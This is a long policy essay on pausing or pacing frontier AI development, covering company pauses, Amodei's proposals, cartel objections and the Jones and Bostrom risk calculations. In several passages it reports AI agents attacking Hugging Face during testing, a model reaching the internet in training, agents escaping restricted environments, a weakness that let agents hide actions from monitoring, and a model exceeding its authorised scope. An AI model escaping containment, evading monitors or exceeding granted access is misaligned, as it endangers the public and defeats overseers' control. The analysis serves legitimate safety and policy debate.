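The record of gradual release is mixed. Altman himself describes social media feeds as misaligned AI, because they keep people scrolling by exploiting short-term desires at the expense of long-term ones. Companies introduced these feeds to billions of people over many years, and the fault became widely known, but it remains because fixing it would cost the companies money. Even with gradual release, people can learn what is wrong with a technology and still have no way to make its owners change it.

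The worst failures of 2026 happened before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and another OpenAI model reached the internet during training. Releasing products slowly would not have prevented either failure. Developers learned from both only because people could still stop the systems.

Progress also has to stay gradual enough for developers to learn from each model before the next one arrives. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. If that continues, developers will have less time to learn from each model.

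### From a conditional promise to a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

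In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, AI could do work in 2027 that takes a person weeks. By June Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse.

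The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July wanted governments to solve that problem. They asked for tools that could slow AI development if necessary, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. An employee who expects superintelligence to go well could still sign as a precaution. Within weeks, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was pausing on its own.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | How it ended |
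|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on models meant for release | Resumed after two weeks, while the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and the riskier training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and most use of them with tools | Resumed on 1 October |
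| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | Start moved from November to January, possibly later |

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI then closed those routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI did not reveal until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses they found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their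 actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Amodei's plan and the reaction to it

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September. He had changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was now helping to build AI and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

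He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, as banking supervisors sometimes do inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and left the other two to negotiation.

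Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public. Holding them back would protect people from misuse of a released model, but both of OpenAI's serious incidents involved models that the public could not use.

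Zuckerberg disagreed that the whole industry needs to slow down and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He holds that each company can judge when to wait. This works when a company notices a danger in its own product and would suffer most of the harm from a failure. It works less well when the danger falls on everyone, because a company that waits bears all the losses from waiting but gets only a small share of the benefit.

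Governments were even less receptive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China while asking it to cooperate on safety.

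On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Forbes and the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it for recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Audits could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but none of the reported terms limits what a company may build or how fast.

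### How much a waiting period would slow

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposed law's five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block those with unacceptable risks. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. For 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a newly trained model that was much more capable than earlier ones to help develop its successors, except in safety work. And an agency could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

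Anthropic has started with a 14-day version of the waiting period, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says could grow over time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because the wait would matter most if self-improvement became very fast. Suppose each model builds the next one and every model has to wait before starting. The number of links the chain can have in a year is then at most 365 divided by the wait in days:

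365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26

365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4

A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, even if each AI could design its successor overnight. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. Companies could also use an older model whose wait was over to start building the next one, so new models might still appear more often than these figures suggest.

At today's speed, a wait has a smaller effect. If a company produced a much better model every 120 days and stopped all work on its successor during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10%. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress by about 43%. In practice, staff would keep working with older models, so the slowdown would be smaller.

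The six-week delay in pretraining can be measured in a similar way. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, then six weeks of progress multiplies it by:

2^(42 ÷ 122) ≈ 1.27

With a six-week delay, a company would have a model able to do a 10-hour task on the day it would otherwise have had one able to do a 12.7-hour task. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true of Anthropic's commercial position. For safety, his first essay set a different standard. He wrote that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is between 6% and 12% of that time.

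The last part of the proposed law could do much more than the waiting period. It would block more capable models until safety has caught up. This is close to the first condition of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, except that the decision would depend on an agency instead of a scientific consensus. Amodei has not proposed any levels, so the law could be nearly a prohibition or have almost no effect. He also prefers limits on capability to limits on computation, but Scher and colleagues rejected capability limits as impractical for their treaty.

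Supporters of a ban were not satisfied. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Greg Casar, one of the two sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence, says that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Amodei had also asked for a law, but his would regulate the work that Casar wants to ban.

### The goal is still there

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". On 6 September, between its two pauses, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

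An automated researcher would bring recursive self-improvement much closer, even though it would not be a superintelligence and people could still choose its projects. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Anthropic and OpenAI can agree on pacing and still disagree about how much AI research to hand over to AI. The 2028 target shows that OpenAI, at least, regards a slowdown as a safer way to continue.

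### Would a slowdown be a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a slowdown agreed among the leading firms would work as a cartel. Competitors in a cartel agree to limit what they produce or keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, has made a similar charge.

Amodei's own words lend the charge some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would give the leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses customers, but if all the leaders slow down together, each keeps its market position. Such an arrangement would resemble the coordination between competitors that antitrust law restricts.

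If only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, though, smaller companies like Cohere would catch up. The danger for smaller companies is rules that the leaders help write and everyone must follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes this argument in Freedom Bunker. He expects the established companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and then "close the club" behind them. He also distrusts the regulator, and complains that Amodei has many ideas for aligning AI but doesn't say how to align the officials who could switch it off.

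Amodei answers that the law would cover only frontier companies, not smaller ones. That works for a company that sells modest models to businesses, but it is less helpful to one that wants to compete at the frontier, because the rules would begin to apply just as it caught up. It would then face evaluations, audits and waiting periods before it had the income to pay for them.

He also accepts that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. In his second essay he argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public. He wants compulsory rules like those in aviation and medicine. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily on standards, since laws take time. The cartel objection is strongest during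 that interval, when the leading firms would be making their own rules without legislation to bind them.

Fishing fleets that agree to limit their catch also restrict production and sometimes raise prices, but few people object if the fish would otherwise disappear. The limits are acceptable because they protect something outside the business and because outsiders can count the fish. An AI slowdown would need to meet the same conditions. It would hardly resemble a cartel if companies delayed only the training of dangerous models, published their reasons and let outsiders check. But Gomez would be right if the companies shared a private schedule and used it to protect their prices.

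### What the pauses show about a halt

The pauses disprove the claim that companies in a race cannot stop at all. OpenAI stopped training its best models in September and resumed 11 days later, apparently without serious damage to its business. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Anthropic still went public in November.

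Anthropic also seems to be using the time to work on alignment and security. Diario TI reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to these and related areas, with more than 100 to follow, and that it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

All the pauses in the table were short, however, and each company decided when to resume. OpenAI's September pause had the fairly clear purpose of finding and fixing holes in its security. A halt until alignment is solved would have no comparable list of things to fix, and could last for decades. Eleven days without training is weak evidence that a company could survive ten years without it, or that its investors would let it try.

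Outsiders also have trouble checking what happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The company told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing, before presenting it as a safety measure in Amodei's essay. Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk. But anyone enforcing a halt would need to know what was running in the data centre, and they couldn't learn that from an essay or a prospectus. Embedded evaluators might be able to inform them, if they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

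Not all competitors slowed down while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic also kept selling, and released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A voluntary pause by one company therefore delays that company's next model far more than it slows the industry.

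Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is then the main remaining reason to think a wider halt infeasible. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a long halt in the United States alone would lose that lead. But he thinks export controls on chips, protection against the theft of models and limits on China's access to foreign data centres can preserve the lead during a slowdown. A general halt would depend on many of the same controls. The better they work, the weaker his argument that a halt is infeasible, and the more his case against one depends on his belief that companies can build superintelligence safely.

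## Two calculations of how much risk the benefits would justify

If AI could cure most diseases within a decade, as Amodei hopes, some risk of catastrophe might be worth taking. Two academics have tried to calculate how much risk people should accept. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth, and Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), weighs it against longer lives. Neither tries to estimate how dangerous superintelligence is.

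### Growth against survival

In Jones's simplest model, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g* for every year that society uses it. Each of those years also carries a probability *d* of human extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep what it has gained and face no further risk. It should continue as long as:

*d* × *v* ≤ *g*, which means *v* ≤ *g* ÷ *d*

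Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. For the United States, Jones uses about $250,000 for a year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. At some point *v* reaches *g* ÷ *d*, and society should stop.

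Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, and *d* at 1%, so society stops when *v* reaches 10. He first assumes logarithmic utility, which means every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. In that case *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

6 + ln *c* = 10, so *c* = e^4 ≈ 55

Years of AI use = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40

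Chance of survival = e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.67

Society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk, *d*, is 2%, then *g* ÷ *d* is only 5. The value of life is already above that, so society should never start. It should start only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, and nobody knows whether it is. Jones says his own two figures are "completely made up".

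### Why the answer moves so far

Economists use a risk-aversion parameter to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a parameter of 1. With a parameter of 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, and the calculation becomes:

7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* = 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.57

Years of AI use = ln 1.57 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 4.5

| Risk aversion | Wellbeing today | Wellbeing with infinite wealth | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
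|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | No limit | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The wellbeing columns, in which death counts as zero, show why the results differ. With a parameter of 2, unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now. Becoming 55 times richer would raise wellbeing from 6 to 6.98, and a 67% chance of 6.98 is worth about 4.7, much worse than staying at 6. With logarithmic utility, the same increase in wealth raises wellbeing to 10, and a 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7. For a society with a parameter of 2, even the best plan, the 4.5-year run, improves its prospects by only about 1.4%.

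Jones doesn't claim to know the right parameter, but he finds it unappealing that, under logarithmic utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for immediate infinite consumption. Many economists use values above 1 partly to avoid such results. With those values, if growth were the only benefit, his model would favour caution unless the risk were very low.

His model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept, although the same decision would affect both. With a parameter of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

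### What longer lives add

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, growth is much faster, and medicine may also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
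|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a parameter of 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while doubling lifespans raises it by 24. A hundredth car adds little for someone who already has 99, but an extra year of healthy life adds a full year of everything a person enjoys. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are both measured in years lived, so diminishing returns to consumption don't apply.

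The argument for taking a large gamble therefore depends far more on medicine than on wealth. The median AI researcher puts the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 5%, which is slightly too high to justify the gamble for growth alone but well below the acceptable limit if lifespans double.

Jones also leaves out the option of waiting, though he says it may be best to delay AI while safety research lowers the risk. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. He added a correction in August 2025 because his code had produced answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best available. The corrected code shows that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

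### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. People who want a halt often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because a healthy person who refuses to play can expect to live. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a century or so unless medicine changes drastically.

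He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Let *L*₀ be their remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and *L*₁ their life expectancy if it goes well. If launching it now carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *x* < 1 − *L*₀ ÷ *L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *L*₁, he assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average, and the highest acceptable risk is:

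1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

Jones gives a simplified example that follows the same rule, in which people should accept a risk of up to 50% if lifespans double and nothing else changes. Bostrom's figure is much higher because he assumes that lives would become 35 times longer. If superintelligence added only 20 years, his formula would give a maximum acceptable risk of 33%.

The 97% figure applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. Launching at that risk would be reckless if a few years of research could make it much smaller.

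### When waiting pays

Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, so an extra 2% of people would survive the launch. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of all people, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and Bostrom calculates that the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting saves 5% of people and loses 1.25%, so the best delay is much longer, about 9.4 years.

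His equations also give the level of risk at which waiting should end:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

In this formula *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 ÷ 40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400) and *r* is the rate at which research lowers the risk. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19%, so even after the best possible delay people would launch a system with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing them all. If research halved the risk every year, they would wait until the risk was about 3.4%. If research lowered it by only 1% a year, they would launch at a risk of 69%.

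The surgical comparison explains this seemingly odd last result, that worse safety research leads to a riskier launch. A patient who will soon die gains little by postponing the operation if the surgeon is hardly improving.

The result also depends on how people value distant years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, and all years count equally, the best plan is to launch at once. If each year instead counts 3% less than the year before, the best plan is to wait 29 years. With that discount, if life after superintelligence is twice as good, the best plan is again to launch at once. Bostrom says that such adjustments leave his overall picture intact, which is true if safety progress is fast. If progress is slow, as supporters of a halt expect, modest changes in people's preferences can shift the best plan between launching at once and waiting decades.

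### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they deploy it widely, because they could then study the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. In this scenario, a starting risk of 20% justifies a pause of about nine months, and a starting risk of 50% justifies 1.3 years.

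If society could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, then at either of these risks it should skip the five years, build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would adjust the length of the pause as test results came in, shortening it if they were good and extending it if they were bad.

MIRI's draft treaty would stop development well before this point. The disagreement is partly about whether it is safe to keep an AGI in a laboratory. Bostrom's models assume that the whole risk of an AI takeover comes at launch, not during the months of study before it. That assumption looks optimistic, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If an AGI could take over while being studied, there would be less reason to hurry to build one.

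Bostrom would rather have a leading company pause while it is ahead than have governments impose a pause. A company's pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium might push AI into military programmes, and a worldwide ban might never end. He also worries that people who pause too early, and see nothing bad happen, will be less willing to pause when it matters. These concerns are sensible, but he also says that the leading company is only a few months ahead. A pause of 1.3 years would usually outlast that lead, so rivals would have to stop too. He does allow for an agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited time under inspection.

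He adds that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. Critics, including the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead*, have still treated the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so his objection isn't only about people yet to be born.

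### Counting people who do not exist yet

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though every year of delay loses some future lives. A technologically advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe.

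This is because a delay would lose far less of the future than extinction, which would lose all of it. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years. A century of delay would use up one ten-millionth of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would save ten million years on average. On this view, launching at a 19% risk would be indefensible if another century of research could bring it down to 18%.

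Waiting forever could still be wrong, because something else might destroy civilisation while we wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against this background danger. In the model, it is surprisingly easy for a risk of a few percent to be worth taking for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who cared about their own survival would accept a higher risk.

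Jones finds that giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings wealth but not longer lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as distant generations count for more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If later generations could get the same medicine after another century of safety work, they would have little reason to want people today to take the risk.

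Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online objected strongly to its leaving out future people. One argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on people in the distant future. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether there are any. That seems right, since most people would be horrified to learn that nobody could ever have another child, even if everyone alive stayed healthy and happy. Another reader, however, cited a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly.

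Bostrom also told his critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, and he has left the interests of future generations for later work. This concession is important because Bostrom wrote in the abstract of his 2003 paper that some mixed views would also put safety first. Even if someone gives future people only a small share of the weight, there may be enough of them to decide the matter.

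### Are the benefits invented?

Nobody has shown that superintelligence would cure ageing. If a successful superintelligence had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, the average would be 176 years, and Bostrom's formula would give an acceptable risk of 77%. If the chance were 1%, the average would be 53.6 years and the acceptable risk 25%.

Bostrom could take this as evidence that his argument survives a lot of scepticism. It also shows how much the result depends on the size of the possible benefit. Few people would accept a one-in-four chance of dying at once in return for a 1% chance of living for 1,400 years, so a formula that favours this trade probably doesn't reflect what they want.

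The medical benefits may also arrive without superintelligence, as Suleyman expects. Bostrom agrees that this would change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, because people could stay alive while developers got better at making it safe. A ban on superintelligence would therefore be much easier to defend on Bostrom's terms if governments also spent heavily on narrow medical AI.

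His basic formula also has only two outcomes, extinction and success. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make survival more likely than the formula assumes. But survivors might live under a permanent dictatorship, or have no say in their own future. It would be a mistake to count their extra centuries of life as a benefit if they were miserable.

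### Is lifespan the right measure?

The formula treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Somebody who valued years this way would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom admits that few people would accept the toss. When he lets additional years count for gradually less, the best delays become somewhat longer. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 4.4 years.

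Some people hold a stronger view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", that about 70 years is a full life and living much longer adds little. He accepts that this would make the best delay significantly longer, because a launch would bring less benefit, especially to the old, and would threaten the young before they have had their 70 years.

He replies that people are thinking of old age as it is now, with illness, loneliness and dying friends, and that centuries of youthful health among friends who also lived on would be different. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others assume, but it can't show that a thousandth year would be worth as much as an eightieth, because nobody has lived that long. Many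 religious writers have a further reason for doubt, because they regard a limited life as part of being human.

Lifespan also leaves out much of what people care about. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said they want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense. Bostrom replies that people who love their grandchildren may want to wait, but those who love their ageing parents may want to hurry. He also suggests that AI could help people understand the world, most of which is already a mystery to them. He has no similar answer to the wish for the world to continue, which he says belongs in an analysis of existential risk.

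### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have an operation, a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for eight billion people, most of whom they could never ask. The same reader complained that Bostrom's comparison replaces the patient with a planner. Bostrom replied that working out the pros and cons can inform a choice, whoever ought to make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

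The reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but consent matters even if the calculation is correct. Bostrom himself points out that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and the healthy. His waiting formula shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, research lowers it by a tenth each year, and each person has a constant yearly chance of dying.

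| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Best delay | Risk at which that person would want to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 50% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 75 | 14.7 years | 11% |

An 85-year-old might reasonably take the 50% gamble, but a child with 75 years ahead of her would have to take it too, even though waiting would be much better for her. With ordinary surgery, each could choose separately.

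Societies impose some risks without asking each person. A new airport slightly raises the chance that a plane will crash into a nearby house, including the houses of residents who voted against it. People tolerate this because the risk is tiny, they can move away, and courts can close an unsafe airport. None of these conditions holds for a superintelligence with a 19% chance of killing everyone. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for strong public support before anyone builds one. That support would be a kind of collective consent, but it would still expose a minority to a danger they had refused.

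A ban would also be imposed on some people without their consent. A woman with a fatal illness, for example, might want to accept the risk of superintelligence for the chance that it would save her. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, and on that view a launch needs stronger consent than a delay. Even for those who reject that distinction, a ban is easier to reverse. Voters who regretted it could repeal it, though too late for her, whereas a launch that caused extinction could not be undone.

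## AI as Normal Technology and the case that the concept is too contested for policy

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a definite thing that society can adopt, delay or refuse, as Jones and Bostrom treat it. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They want governments to prepare society for AI's effects instead of restricting its development.

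Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades and left people in charge. They intend the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They present the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement.

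### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea, common among people who expect superintelligence, that intelligence is a single scale with animals at the lower end, humans above them and machines about to overtake humans. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are "slippery concepts" that have clouded thinking about advanced AI. Existing systems are hard to place on a single scale because they outperform experts at some tasks but understand other tasks less well than a toddler does.

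They replace intelligence with capability and power, which they explain most clearly in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025). Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and it belongs to the system. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people connect the system to. A program that could run a bank well has no power over a bank that doesn't give it access. They think Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" confuses the two, because it includes both proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and ordering materials or directing experiments, which people would have to allow.

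If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, AI could become far more capable without getting out of control, because people could keep treating it as a tool. Companies would have commercial reasons to supervise it, as makers of self-driving cars did, and regulators could give them more reasons.

The distinction between capability and power is weak because the capability to break into computers brings power with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had given them access to. Ten months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They could answer that better security would have stopped the agents, but the break-in still shows that AI can gain power without people choosing to hand it over.

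The same attack is awkward for another claim in "AI as Normal Technology", that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it, because OpenAI was testing the agents and had not released them.

### Why adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods, such as language models, from the products that companies build with them and from people's decisions to use those products. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Electricity and computing took decades to spread through the economy after the main technical advances. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long.

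Their 2025 guide gives some recent examples. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Most American doctors surveyed said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone involved knows its drawbacks.

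They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI that redesigned itself overnight would still need data, chips and permission to act. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't and won't allow this.

By May 2026, when *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* came out, the economic evidence supported the normal-technology view. The paper cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that GDP growth had been average, that unemployment was below 5% and that employment was still rising in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But it also says that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. A criminal can use a new AI system to attack a hospital immediately, even though the hospital may need years to reorganise around the same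 system.

### Resilience instead of restriction

For dangers of that kind, "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and repairing harm. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking could pay hospitals to replace old software. One worried about engineered viruses could pay for faster vaccine production. Both measures would also help against human hackers and natural epidemics, so the money would not be wasted if the forecasts about AI were wrong.

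Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic restrictions would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology. They expect its main harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, which could easily increase if rules left AI in the hands of a few licensed companies. They do not oppose regulation in general. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

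Resilience makes sense for disasters that people can survive and repair. It does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think nobody would survive the first failure. So the choice between resilience and a halt depends on whether such a failure is possible, and renaming intelligence as capability doesn't settle that.

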